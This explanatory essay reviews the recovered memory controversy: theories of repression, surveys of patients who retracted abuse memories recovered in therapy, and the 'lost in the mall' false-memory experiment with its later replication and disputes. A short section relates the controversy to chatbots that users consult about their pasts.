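# What the recovered memory controversy teaches AI systems that help people interpret themselves

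## Recovered, repressed and false memories: the terms and the dispute

The recovered memory controversy was a dispute over adults who came to remember childhood abuse, usually sexual, that they had previously been unaware of. It began in the United States in the 1980s, peaked in the 1990s, and involved psychotherapists, memory researchers, courts and many families. Some of the memories were true, but others were of events that never happened, and a number of patients had formed these false memories with the help of therapists who felt sure there was abuse to uncover. Professional bodies eventually issued rules on how helpers should talk to people about a past they cannot remember.

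Those rules have become interesting again because millions of people now bring the same sort of question to chatbots, asking why they are the way they are and what happened to them. Such questions are hard for any helper, human or machine. Child abuse is common, and many people who report it late are telling the truth, but a person can also sincerely remember abuse in vivid detail and be wrong.

### Remembering and believing

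Psychologists think of remembering as reconstruction, in which the mind puts an episode together each time from stored fragments and general knowledge. Dodier, Barzykowski and Souchay (2023), in *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*, use an everyday example to explain an influential model of this. Memory holds whole periods of life (being a child) and general events (summers with the grandparents) at its higher levels, and sensory details, such as those of eating cherries straight from the tree, at the lowest. A cue, which may be a deliberate effort to remember or just the sight of a cherry, activates some of these pieces, and they come together as an episode. The person notices the memory only after this, and may work out what it means later still.

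This usually works well, but a fragment can also come from a photograph, someone else's story or a question, and the person remembering often cannot tell where it came from.

Suppose an aunt tells a man that he locked himself in the bathroom at her wedding when he was four, but she is thinking of his cousin. If he believes her and repeats the story but pictures nothing, he has a false belief about the past. If after a few tellings he can see the green tiles and hear his father hammering on the door, he has a false memory, which is an experience of remembering something that did not happen.

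People can also keep a recollection after they have largely stopped believing in the event, sometimes because someone else has said the memory is wrong. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) describes these as "nonbelieved memories". Experimenters therefore score belief and recollection separately. *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes participants who remembered an invented event from those who only accepted that it had taken place. The distinction may be little comfort to a family facing an accusation, since a firm belief is enough to lead someone to make one.

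### Four origins of a recovered memory

A recovered memory is a memory of an event that the person reports having been unaware of until the memory came back. The term applies whether or not the event happened, and it covers at least four different histories.

Some people forget a real event and later recall it. Dodier and colleagues cite a sixteen-year-old girl who heard her great-uncle's name in conversation and suddenly remembered him abusing her when she was eight. She said she had not known of it until that moment. Dodier and colleagues favour ordinary forgetting as the explanation. A young child may find abuse odd and confusing without understanding what it is, and then rarely think about it. The memory fades like other memories until a name or a place brings it back.

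Others overestimate how long they went without remembering the abuse. They told someone about it years earlier, forgot having done so, and now experience the memory as new. Psychologists call this the "forgot it all along" effect. Geraerts, Arnold and colleagues (2006) studied it in two experiments, reported in *Forgetting of prior remembering in persons reporting recovered memories*. They compared people who reported recovered memories of abuse, people who had always remembered their abuse, and people with no history of abuse, and tested whether participants would forget that they had already recalled an item.

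A person may also have always remembered the event but only come to understand it as abuse in adulthood. This is common. In a survey of 3,346 people in France, which Otgaar and colleagues summarise, about a third of those who reported recovered memories said they had had the memory all along and had reinterpreted it. The new understanding can be as distressing as a new memory. *A New Solution to the Recovered Memory Debate* (McNally and Geraerts, 2009) argues that some recovered memories can be explained without repression or false memory. In these cases, people did not experience the abuse as traumatic at the time, went years without thinking of it or forgot that they had thought of it, and then encountered a reminder.

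The remaining possibility is that someone else suggested the event. Suggestion is any cue from another person, intended or not, that changes what someone believes or remembers. In the clinics of the 1990s, it often began when a therapist took an eating disorder or depression as a sign of abuse that the patient had forgotten. The therapist and patient then searched for memories of the abuse using hypnosis, guided imagery, dream interpretation or diaries. Methods that therapists use to find memories the patient does not have are called memory recovery techniques. They produce images, and a patient who has already heard what to expect has a ready way to interpret those images.

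Suggestion can also occur without a therapist. In the French survey, 90% of the recovered memories that people had previously been unaware of came back outside therapy, and Otgaar and colleagues point to conversations with peers and media coverage of abuse as the prompts. That figure does not separate true memories from false ones. Brewin (2020), in *Tilting at Windmills*, adds that some clients convince themselves, for whatever reason, that they were abused. On this account, part of a therapist's job is to explain that even a highly emotional image that comes to mind on its own may not reflect a real event.

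A person who has such a memory cannot easily judge which of these histories produced it. Researchers therefore look for corroboration, meaning evidence for or against the memory beyond the person's own recollection. Geraerts, Schooler and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *The Reality of Recovered Memories* (2007). They used newspaper advertisements to recruit 128 adults who remembered being sexually abused as children. Seventy-one had always remembered the abuse, 41 had recovered the memory outside therapy, and 16 had recovered it in therapy. Two raters who did not know each participant's group then interviewed other people. They counted a memory as corroborated if someone had heard about the abuse within a week of it happening, if someone else reported abuse by the same perpetrator, or if the perpetrator admitted it.

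The raters found corroboration for 45% of the continuous memories and 37% of those recovered outside therapy, a difference that could be due to chance. They found none for the 16 recovered in therapy. People in the therapy group had also been much less surprised when the memory came, which fits the idea that they had been expecting it. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Recovered-Memory Experiences of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, a later paper from the same researchers, supports this idea with the finding that people who had recovered memories through suggestive therapy were unusually susceptible to constructing false ones.

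The group had only sixteen people, and suggestion is only one possible reason that none of their memories were corroborated. Geraerts and colleagues raised another: people who never told anyone about their abuse might be more likely to need therapy, and their memories might be harder to corroborate. Their data gave this explanation no direct support. The Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the study, made a similar point in *Discriminating Fact from Fiction in Recovered Memories of Childhood Sexual Abuse*, that a lack of confirmation does not make a memory false. Another weakness is that so much of this evidence comes from one research group. The journal *Memory* retracted a different paper by Geraerts, on thought suppression and recovered memories, after a long dispute among its co-authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Bad memory repressed sexual abuse memory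 paper retracted for data inconsistencies* (2013), an institutional investigation made no finding of misconduct against Geraerts.

### The "memory wars"

The idea that the mind buries unbearable experiences goes back to Freud and the physician-hypnotists of the late nineteenth century. It became popular again in the United States in the 1980s, when child sexual abuse was finally getting public attention. Self-help books such as *The Courage to Heal* (1988), by Ellen Bass and Laura Davis, introduced it to many readers, and some therapists began to search for hidden abuse in patients who had reported none. Patients accused parents and other relatives, and some patients went to court. In 1990 a California jury convicted George Franklin of a 1969 murder based on his daughter's recovered memory. A judge overturned the conviction in 1995, and prosecutors announced the following year that they would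 not retry him.

The scientific backlash came in the same decade. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studied eyewitness errors, published an influential critique of repressed memory in 1993. Two years later, she and Jacqueline Pickrell reported that they had led some students to remember a childhood mishap that the experimenters had made up. Also in 1995, Frederick Crews, a literary critic and opponent of Freud, gave the dispute its lasting name, "the memory wars". Professional bodies reviewed the evidence and warned their members against suggestive methods, and by the new century many scholars assumed that the dispute was settled.

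### Repression and dissociative amnesia: the dispute as it stands

The unresolved part of the dispute concerns repressed memories, which the mind supposedly blocks from awareness because they are too painful, and stores intact. *The Return of the Repressed* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2019) identifies three claims in this idea: that people repress traumatic experiences, that the repressed material makes them ill, and that they must recover it to get better. A therapist could accept the first claim without searching for a patient's repressed memories, but the third gave people a reason to search.

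The leading critics today are Henry Otgaar of Maastricht University, Mark Howe and Lawrence Patihis. They argue mainly from evidence that survivors of the Holocaust, of Japanese internment camps and of sexual abuse generally remember the central facts of their experiences, and that people with post-traumatic stress disorder tend to suffer from intrusive memories. Otgaar and colleagues conclude that complete loss of a traumatic memory is rare, which still leaves room for real cases. There is also evidence on the other side. When Linda Williams reinterviewed women with documented histories of childhood abuse in the early 1990s, 38% did not report the episode on record. The critics reply that ordinary forgetting or a reluctance to talk can account for this.

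They also call repression untestable, since no researcher can examine a memory that is by definition inaccessible. This objection seems weaker, because a researcher could in principle compare a recovered memory with a record made at the time. But even a perfect match would show only that the memory was lost and then returned, not that pain caused the loss.

Chris Brewin, a clinical psychologist at University College London, considers it well established that people sometimes forget traumatic events completely and remember them later, and that other people have often corroborated what they remembered. Repression, in Brewin's account, is one proposed explanation among several, and hardly anyone still defends its unconscious form. Brewin mapped the most influential works in the field, read the ones that critics accuse of promoting repression, and found none that specifically endorsed the unconscious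 version. A separate French survey asked members of the public about abuse they had come to remember in therapy, and its results didn't fit the claim that therapists plant the idea of abuse. Clients were more likely than therapists to raise the subject first, and recoveries were most likely in behaviour therapy, which has no concept of repression and traditionally spends little time on childhood. Brewin worries that a campaign against a doubtful mechanism will discredit genuine victims in court.

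The critics Otgaar and colleagues replied in 2021 with passages from the same works that do seem to assume unconscious repression, including one about memories that "had been entirely repressed". They also found the idea in the main American diagnostic manual, under the name dissociative amnesia. This is an inability to recall important autobiographical information, usually after trauma or severe stress, that ordinary forgetting and brain damage do not explain. The manual describes it as "always potentially reversible because the memory has been successfully stored". The quotations are good evidence that the idea has survived in print, and surveys show that many therapists and members of the public believe it. Brewin's doubts have more force on the question of how often therapists still act on the idea.

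Some defenders of dissociative amnesia go further than Brewin. Markowitsch and Staniloiu (2025), in *Dissociative amnesia*, argue that it is a valid diagnosis with a centuries-long history, that it arises when people face stress or trauma they cannot cope with, and that brain imaging shows distinct neural correlates. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia*, reply that some of the triggers in that paper were blows to the head. They cite a review of 128 published cases, about a third of which had a possible physical cause, and recommend the neutral label "amnesia of uncertain aetiology" when doctors cannot rule out injury or pretence.

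The imaging evidence is limited so far. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* studied only two patients. One of them, after recovering, pretended to have amnesia in the scanner, and the brain activity differed from what researchers had recorded during the illness. This is some evidence against faking, but the paper calls for replication. *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory* (2025) takes the critics' side, concluding that the research as a whole makes no convincing case for a biological basis.

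Even if the diagnosis is sound, it may not do much to support the case for buried memories of childhood abuse. *Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Functional Amnesia*, a clinical review that accepts the condition as established, describes patients who most often forget emotionally important periods of their lives and may be unable to recall their relationships or work history. Such patients can usually say that something is missing. Their case is rather different from that of an adult with a continuous life story who discovers one hidden series of assaults in it.

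Mangiulli, Battista and colleagues (2026) call the debate unresolved in *Repressed Memory and Dissociative Amnesia in Court*. Of the 77 Belgian judges, prosecutors and lawyers they surveyed, 33 knew of proceedings in which a claim of repressed memory had played a role. A helper does not have to wait for the dispute over the mechanism to be settled, because Brewin and the critics agree that a recovered memory may be true or false, and Brewin adds that it may be a mixture. Both also regard suggestive attempts to recover memories that a patient does not have as dangerous.

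### The chatbots in question

People ask several kinds of chatbot about their past. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, act as a friend or partner and continue the relationship from day to day. Coaching chatbots help with goals, habits and decisions, and the conversation soon turns to why the user keeps failing at them. Therapy chatbots offer exercises taken from psychological treatment or act as a counsellor. General assistants such as ChatGPT also belong here, because people who would never look for a therapy product will still ask the assistant they use for work why they cannot bear to be touched.

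Most of the French respondents recovered their memories through talking with someone who was not a therapist or reading something on a screen. Talking with a chatbot combines the two, so most of these conversations are more like those settings than like the hypnosis sessions of 1990. Suggestion can be unintentional, so a friendly guess about the user's childhood can be enough to suggest a memory.

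## Patients who recovered memories of abuse in therapy and later withdrew them

A retractor is someone who reported being abused and later withdrew the claim. Retractors seem to be uncommon. Otgaar and colleagues cite a survey of 1,847 American families who said a relative had falsely accused them of abuse, and only 8% of the accusers had taken the accusation back. But retractors came to believe something about their own past and later stopped believing it, so they can describe how a person comes to accept a helper's suggestion as part of their life.

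### Lynn Price Gondolf

Lynn Price Gondolf was one of the first retractors to speak publicly. Her uncle raped her repeatedly during the summers she spent with him in Oklahoma from age seven to thirteen, and she never forgot it. He bought her breakfast beforehand and gave her a dollar for candy afterwards. She said in Mother Jones' *Where Truth Lies* (1993) that this was probably why food became a problem for her. In the late 1980s she saw a therapist about her bingeing and purging, and told him about her uncle.

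The therapist said Gondolf did not seem to show enough emotion. According to Otgaar and colleagues, he also found her symptoms so severe that he began to suggest her parents had abused her as well. He looked for signs of this in her dreams and in what she wrote while in a trance. During more than a year of individual and group therapy, Gondolf came to remember her father raping her. She lost her job, became addicted to several medications and thought about suicide. Gondolf recalled that when a patient said her parents had cared for her, the therapist took it as denial. Every woman in her therapy group eventually reported repressed memories of childhood abuse, and one killed herself after discovering such a memory.

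Accounts differ on how Gondolf got out. In the magazine's account, she had to stop therapy when her insurance ran out, and she started to go over the memories on her own. Otgaar and colleagues credit a second therapist and a drug rehabilitation programme, which turned her attention to the present. Both may be right, since one could have followed the other. She was too ashamed to contact her parents for another two years, but they eventually reconciled.

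Neither version includes outside evidence about her father, so the conclusion that he was innocent is Gondolf's own. If she is right, a general policy of believing or doubting patients would not have helped her. A therapist who doubted reports of abuse would have failed her when she described what her uncle did. Her therapist went wrong by adding a second abuser to the one she had told him about, and the real abuse probably made what he added easier to believe.

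### How the belief took hold

Three surveys from the period show that much of Gondolf's story was typical of retractors. In *First Glimpse*, Nelson and Simpson (1994) interviewed by telephone 20 retractors they had found through an informal network of people with similar experiences. Nineteen had recovered their memories during therapy. The other had never had therapy, and all her memories came after she read *The Courage to Heal*. All 20 said they had no such memories beforehand.

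A year later Lief and Fetkewicz published a survey of 40 retractors, which Otgaar and colleagues summarise. Thirty-seven had recovered their memories in therapy, and 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Ost, Costall and Bull report the remaining survey in *False Confessions and False Memories*. They used questionnaires from 20 retractors whom they had reached through British and American societies for people affected by false memories.

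The patients wanted to know what was causing their troubles, and the therapist they trusted already had an explanation. Nelson and Simpson interviewed one patient whose therapist claimed at their second meeting to know that there had been sexual abuse, because the patient had a problem with "control issues". A psychiatrist told another woman, surveyed by Ost and colleagues, that she must be repressing something, or her medication would have worked. In that survey, 80% said someone had told them unequivocally that they must have been abused.

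The search for memories could be intensive. Seventeen of Nelson and Simpson's 20 retractors had undergone hypnosis. One patient in the questionnaire survey had about 70 interviews under sodium amytal, a barbiturate with an undeserved reputation as a truth serum. The search also changed the memories it produced. One retractor described memories that started as a visual fragment and, as the patient elaborated on them, engaged the other senses until they felt like real events.

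Patients also learned which memories were welcome. One therapist was silent for long stretches and often responded only when the patient said something connected with sexual abuse. The patient hated the silence, so she sometimes made herself think about the subject. Therapy groups could show their approval much more openly. In one group, a woman who had just recovered a memory would often say that she must be crazy and that it couldn't have happened. The leader then invited her to ask the other members for a "reality check", and they praised her courage and assured her that she could not be making it up.

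Fourteen of Nelson and Simpson's interviewees recovered further memories in groups like this, and all but one said members' memories were similar or identical. One group began with eating disorders and moved on to childhood sexual abuse, then incest, then abuse by satanic cults. Eight of its ten members ended up with memories of cults, and the other two were told they were in denial. Some material also came from books and films. Two interviewees who lived 1,500 miles apart and had never met both remembered their mothers giving them a cold enema. Each later traced the scene to the film *Sybil*.

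All 20 patients Nelson and Simpson interviewed had regularly doubted their memories. When they said so, therapists typically replied that they were in denial. One patient heard for four years that doubting the memories proved they were real. Once a therapist counts doubt as evidence of abuse, a patient can say little that would count as evidence against it.

Accepting the memories could also change patients' identities and relationships. Some retractors said their whole lives had come to revolve around being a survivor of abuse. Half of the retractors who answered Ost and colleagues had been advised to avoid the person they accused or to keep quiet about what happened in therapy. One therapist told a patient to refuse gifts from her parents and to get an answering machine so she could avoid speaking to her mother. Such advice makes sense when a parent is dangerous, but if the accusation is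 false, it cuts the patient off from the people most likely to know that it is false.

Ost and colleagues compared retractors' accounts with false confessions to the police. The sociologist Richard Ofshe had identified four tactics that lead suspects to believe they committed a crime they cannot remember: repeated assertions that they are guilty, isolation from anyone who might disagree, long and emotional questioning, and a jointly developed explanation of why they do not remember. Retractors described a counterpart to each tactic, with repression as the explanation.

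But four of the 20 had suspected abuse before they entered therapy, in some cases because a friend or a professional had raised it. Three resembled suspects who confess to escape pressure and retract the confession once the pressure ends. The remaining thirteen went on believing they had been abused when they were outside the consulting room. The comparison with confessions is useful because other evidence sometimes proves that a confession is false. Ost and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits, since a suspect who confesses may go to prison, while a patient who reports abuse can expect sympathy and hopes to get better. Less pressure might therefore be enough to produce a false report of abuse.

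### *The Courage to Heal*

Of the 40 retractors Lief and Fetkewicz studied, 28 had read Bass and Davis's *The Courage to Heal*. *Heretical Texts* (Haaken, 1999) analyses the popular appeal of the book, which many people considered the "bible" of the survivors' movement. The book describes symptoms that supposedly indicate repressed memories of abuse. In the most notorious passage of the first edition, Bass and Davis wrote that if readers could not remember any specific instance of abuse but still had a feeling that something abusive had happened, "it probably did". *Why The Courage to Heal Isn't on My Recommended Reading List* (Gray, 2011) quotes the line as an example of a "reckless approach to traumatic memory", though Gray had found the book helpful in some ways on first reading it.

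The third edition included a long reply to critics, *Honoring the Truth*, in which Bass and Davis (1994) complained that journalists had quoted the book out of context and nearly always told the story from the side of the accused. They called self-doubt a natural part of healing. They argued that many survivors would find it hard to believe themselves because they had spent their lives pretending that the abuse had not happened, or had heard from their families that they were crazy.

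History supported Bass and Davis in offering this reassurance. In 1953, for example, Alfred Kinsey's team reported that most of the women in their sample who had been sexually abused as girls had been frightened by it, and then wrote that it was difficult to see why a child should be disturbed. Reassurance was probably good for a reader who had always remembered being abused and whose family denied it. But people with only a vague feeling and a list of symptoms also read the advice not to take their doubts too seriously. Bass and Davis could not know which kind of reader had picked up the book. One of Nelson and Simpson's interviewees was 12 or 13 when a relative who thought she had symptoms of abuse handed her a copy, which gave her nightmares.

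### Three explanations

Otgaar and colleagues describe three models, proposed by the psychologist Joseph de Rivera, of how retractors had come to believe they were abused. In the mind-control model, patients trust the therapist completely as an authority and stop making their own judgements. In the narrative model, people are always constructing a story about who they are. An unhappy patient looks for a cause, then works out a story with the therapist in which the cause is abuse. In the role-enactment model, the patient takes on the role of a survivor and interprets each symptom accordingly.

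De Rivera first interviewed four retractors and found that two fitted the mind-control model and two the narrative model. In a later study of 56 retractors, 23 mainly fitted the mind-control model, 10 the narrative model and two the role-enactment model. The other 21 fitted a mixture of models.

These numbers might overstate the role of authority. They come from what retractors said after they had rejected the memories, and another researcher, DeGloma, found that retractors often described their therapists as brainwashing them. That may be accurate, but it is also less painful than believing they helped invent the accusation themselves. Still, the narrative cases are more interesting for understanding chatbots, because they require only a person who badly wants an explanation and a helper willing to develop one, not a domineering expert.

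### How people got out

Retractors generally report that they took longer to decide their memories were false than to recover them. In *A Perfect Symmetry?*, another paper on the same 20 questionnaires, Ost, Costall and Bull found that the first memory came after an average of 8.6 weeks of therapy, excluding two extreme cases. Retractors took an average of 4.5 years to become convinced that their memories were false. Ost and colleagues point out that the questions were not equivalent, because one asked when retractors started remembering and the other asked when they stopped believing the memories.

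Li, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Memory Reports of Retractors Regarding Abuse*, used better-matched questions. They asked 56 retractors, recruited mainly through a Facebook group, how long it had taken to become convinced that the memories were true and then that they were false. Among those who could give exact figures, the averages were about three years and four and a half years. Rejecting the memories still took longer than coming to believe them, but the gap was much smaller.

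Retractors most often changed their minds because of outside evidence. Of the 17 participants who gave Li and colleagues their reasons, eight mentioned such evidence, more than gave any other reason. For three, the main prompt was a magazine article. Retractors usually came across this evidence by accident. One respondent to Ost and colleagues saw a television film about a disputed case, then went to the library to read about false memory. Perhaps an article about strangers could do what years of private doubt had not because it gave patients another explanation for their doubts. The only one they had heard before was denial.

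Thirteen of the retractors who answered Ost and colleagues also compared their recovered memories with ordinary ones, and all thirteen said they were different. Some found the recovered memories suspiciously sharp, while others found them cryptic and without context. One woman could recall what she had "remembered" only as something that happened in a therapy session. Such impressions can make a person doubt a memory, but they don't provide a test that anyone else could use.

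Being out of therapy seems to have helped patients retract. One woman had not seen a therapist for about three years when she retracted, and she was not sure she would ever have done so while in treatment.

Some retractors still had the memories after they stopped believing the abuse had happened. Li and colleagues asked 23 people to rate their memories as they had been before and after the retraction. Belief that the abuse had happened fell by more than half in both the study and the later review, although the two give different starting scores. The average rating for recollection fell only from 4.04 to 3.55, which could be due to chance. By the researchers' criterion, seven of the 23 now had a nonbelieved memory. An experimenter who plants a memory can try to undo it by telling participants where it came from, but retractors rarely have anyone who knows where theirs came from.

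Seventeen of the 23 saw benefits in retracting, such as rebuilding relationships and no longer blaming an innocent person, and 17 had reconciled with the person they had accused. Ten said the greatest drawback was losing friends and family. A few sued their therapists.

### How far to trust the retractors

Researchers found most of the people in these studies through false memory societies, an online group or other retractors, and people in such circles may learn to tell their stories in similar ways. A national survey of 2,326 Americans by Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast avoids this problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Clinical Psychological Science*, people whose therapists had discussed the possibility of repressed memories were 20 times more likely to report recovering some. This fits what retractors say about suggestion, but it does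 not prove that therapists caused the memories. A client who already suspected abuse might have brought up repression first, and the survey could not check whether the memories were true.

Retractors' accounts need checking because they describe their therapy from memory, often years later, and with reason to resent it. Otgaar, Kloft-Heller and colleagues (2025) were able to check one man's account in *A Case Study on Drug-Assisted Psychotherapy and Recovering and Retracting Beliefs*. They interviewed a 54-year-old from the United Kingdom, whom they call JK, and read his medical records. His father had died when he was 12, and at about 18 he saw a psychiatrist for anxiety and facial flushing. JK said that he spoke well of his father until the psychiatrist suggested that his problems came from a repressed memory of his father abusing him. The psychiatrist injected him with a barbiturate to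 bring the memory back. JK saw only images of wolves, which the psychiatrist took as a sign that other men might have been involved too.

JK never remembered any abuse but came to believe it had happened. If he is right that it didn't, he had a false belief about the past rather than a false memory. Like Gondolf, he stopped therapy because he could not pay for it. He gave up the belief about six years later, when his brother showed him a newspaper article about psychiatrists implanting false memories.

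All the relevant documents in JK's file agreed with his account. In one note the psychiatrist planned "to extract the traumas from his childhood", and in another he reported uncovering a history of emotional, physical and sexual abuse. JK says he had remembered no such abuse. The notes are good evidence of what the psychiatrist was trying to do, but they cannot establish what JK's father did.

A retraction can also be wrong. Bogaard (2019), in *Nonbelieved Memories in The False Memory Archive*, distinguishes refuted memories, which are false and correctly rejected, from disowned memories, which are true but rejected by mistake. People may also take back a true accusation under pressure. *Recantations and Retractions in Child Sexual Abuse* (2020) lists urging from other people and fear of reprisals among the motives for withdrawing an allegation. Some critics argue that retractors are suggestible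 people who were swayed first by a therapist and then by their families.

Ost and colleagues designed *A Perfect Symmetry?* to test this. Of the 19 people who answered the question, 16 had felt pressure to recover memories and only three had felt pressure to retract them. Five reported pressure not to retract. Ost and colleagues concede that people who now reject their memories have a motive to remember the pressure this way. But they think this motive doesn't easily explain the timing, because someone who wanted to look like a victim of pressure would claim to have resisted for a long time and escaped quickly, whereas most reported recovering memories quickly and taking longer to retract them. This argument is only moderately convincing, since a quick recovery also makes the therapist look forceful. In the survey of accused families, some accusers had returned to the family before they retracted,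 so the family may have influenced the retraction.

Retractor studies also cannot show how often memories recovered in therapy are false, because they leave out everyone who still believes their recovered memories. In *Accuracy, timing and circumstances of disclosure in therapy*, Dalenberg (1996) and 17 patients who had recovered memories of abuse in therapy searched for evidence for or against those memories. The recovered memories proved as accurate as the ones the patients had always had. Geraerts and colleagues got a very different result for their therapy group, which was about as small. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues saw no principled reason to believe people when they recover a memory and disbelieve them when they retract it, or the other way round.

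## The "lost in the mall" experiment and the argument over what it showed

Retractors can rarely prove what happened in their childhood, so their accounts leave open whether suggestion can produce a memory of an event that never took place. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell made up an event to test this. They told 24 adults that they had once got lost while shopping as children, and six came to remember it at least in part (*The Formation of False Memories*, 1995).

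Lawyers have given this small study a lot of weight. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), Harvey Weinstein's defence team was among those who cited it to cast doubt on accusers' memories. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) quotes an estimate that Loftus has testified or consulted in about 300 cases involving memory. Because of this legal use, the argument over what the experiment showed has gone on for thirty years, and it sharpened after researchers repeated the study and published the transcripts.

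### The procedure

Students at the University of Washington recruited 24 pairs of relatives, mostly a parent and child or two siblings, and the younger of each pair was the participant. The researchers first asked the older relative for three true stories from when the participant was between four and six, leaving out traumatic events and stories the family often told. They also asked where the family used to shop, who went along and which shops the participant would have liked as a child. The older relative had to confirm that the participant had not got lost in a mall at around age five.

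The researchers used these details to write a fourth story. In every version the participant, aged about five, was lost in a mall or large store for a long time, cried, got help from an elderly woman and rejoined the family. One woman read that she had run ahead at the Bremerton K-Mart to be first in line for a blueberry ICEE, a frozen drink, and that a relative had found her crying to an elderly Chinese woman.

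Each participant received a booklet containing the four stories, with the invented one always third. The instructions described the project as a study of childhood memory. Participants wrote down what they remembered about each event, or that they did not remember it. One or two weeks after they returned the booklet, an interviewer asked them about all four events, using bits of each story as cues and pressing for details in a friendly way. Participants rated the clarity of each memory from 1 to 10. The interviewer encouraged them to keep thinking about the events but not to discuss them with anyone, and repeated the interview a week or two later. At the end, the interviewer revealed that one story was false and asked participants to guess which.

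Participants remembered something about 49 of the 72 true events. Seven of the 24 participants recalled the invented event, fully or partly, in the booklet. One of them changed her mind at the first interview, which left six, or 25%. They described the false event in fairly little detail, using about 50 words on average in the booklets, compared with 138 for true events. Among the five people with complete ratings, the average clarity of the false memories rose from 2.8 to 3.6 between interviews, while their true memories averaged 6.3 both times.

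Nineteen of the 24 participants correctly guessed which story was false. Some did so by elimination, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a participant had never believed the story. One woman reasoned that the other three events had definitely happened, then said she still remembered walking around the dressing rooms without finding her mother.

Most children get lost at some point, so perhaps these people were remembering a real occasion. Loftus and Pickrell replied that they had asked about one particular occasion, with named people in a named place. But they also thought that a person gradually forgets that the idea of getting lost came from a suggestion, and merges it with real trips to the mall or stories about other lost children. This is plausible, but it makes the objection harder to test, because the memory would contain pieces of real events under either explanation.

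Loftus and Pickrell called their result an "existence proof" that people could be misled in this way, and made no claim about how many could be. People who later argued about the percentage often expected the result to show more than that.

### The replication

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants and planned their analysis in advance. They followed the original method closely but interviewed people by video. They excluded another 63 people who, according to relatives, might once have got lost in a shopping centre. Interviewers encouraged participants to imagine and speculate, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

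Two coders who had not done the interview read each transcript, and a third settled disagreements. They recorded a full memory if the participant substantially remembered the event, even with minor details missing. A partial memory required at least some remembering, and speculation alone did not count. At the booklet stage, 18 people had a full or partial false memory. The number rose to 24 at the first interview and 43 at the second, which is 35% of the sample. Ten of the 43 memories were full (8% of the sample) and 33 were partial (27%).

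Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants themselves whether they remembered getting lost, before telling them the truth. Only 17 people (14%) said they did. Another 64 (52%) said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. By the participants' own account, the procedure produced nearly four times as many false beliefs as false memories. Eight of the 17 had already reported a memory in the booklet, before anyone interviewed them, which suggests that a written story from a trusted relative accounted for much of the effect.

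The researchers then showed extracts from the interviews to 1,006 members of the public, acting as mock jurors, without warning them that any memory might be false. When the coders had found a full memory, 70% of jurors thought the event had happened, compared with 56% when the coders had found no memory. Jurors seem to have believed the story mainly because it was ordinary and nobody had questioned it, and a false memory made it only somewhat more convincing.

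### Forty-three people or five

Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, so their critics could read what the 43 people had said. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Bernice Andrews, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, and Chris Brewin divided the invented story into six details: the participant's age, the place, being lost for a long time, crying, the elderly woman and the reunion with the family. They then went through the transcripts and counted how many of these details each person explicitly recalled.

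The average number of details recalled was 1.47 out of six. People with full memories recalled an average of 2.7, and nobody recalled more than four. Two of the ten people with full memories did not explicitly recall being lost, nor did 58% of those with partial memories. Thirteen people with partial memories recalled none of the details.

About half of the 43 also described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (Andrews and Brewin, 2025) quotes a participant who could not remember the suggested event but said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". It seems wrong to count that as a false memory. However, nobody checked whether these other events were real, and the relatives had been fairly confident that the participants never got lost while shopping.

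Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five of the 123 participants could reasonably be said to have a false memory. They reached that figure by excluding people who might have been describing a real occasion, requiring a minimum number of the six details, and considering whether participants themselves claimed to remember.

In *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025), Kimberley Wade, Loftus and others object to this figure, which they give as 4%. They mainly argue that all memory is reconstructive, so a false memory will naturally contain real experiences, general knowledge and guesses. If a woman remembers the actual shop and her actual mother but adds an elderly stranger who never existed, the real parts don't make the episode true. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice.

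Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, criticised the way details were counted. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary, they objected that the six details carry equal weight, although being lost is obviously more important than the name of the shopping centre. None of the people with full memories mentioned being five, which is unsurprising because few people state their age when they tell a childhood story. One participant in the replication wrote in the booklet that they remembered only that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to be reunited with "my mam". This answer doesn't mention being lost, but nothing else in the story would explain the relief.

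The replies are convincing about the 4% figure, which looks too low because it excludes people who had a similar experience, and these people may be the easiest to mislead. The replies are less convincing in defence of the 35% figure. Loftus and Pickrell wrote that people can come to believe that "entire events" happened to them, but a person who recalls one detail out of six has not remembered an entire event.

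Neither side's coding was very reliable. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) point out in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* that agreement between coders was as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually want about 0.8.

The same 123 people therefore give very different rates:

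| What counts as being misled | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The participant remembers the event or believes it happened | 81 | 66% |
| Coders find a full or partial memory | 43 | 35% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 17 | 14% |
| Coders find a full memory | 10 | 8% |
| The criteria of Andrews and Brewin | 5 | 4% |

The 14% based on participants' own answers is probably the best single estimate of how many people had the experience of remembering. It is still rough, because three people reported a memory at every stage, even after learning that the researchers had invented the story, and may really have got lost as children. Without them, the figure would be about 11%. The 66% may be more relevant to how many people might act on the suggestion, by avoiding a shop or blaming a parent, because it includes those who believed the story without remembering it.

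### Other studies, other counts

Alan Scoboria and colleagues tried to solve the problem of definitions in 2017 by applying one coding scheme to 423 memory reports from eight implantation studies. They rated how far each person accepted the event, how much imagery they described and how much they added to the story. According to Murphy and colleagues, 11% had a "robust" false memory, 11% a full one and 9% a partial one. A further 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. So about three in ten had at least a partial false memory, and about half accepted the false event at least to some degree.

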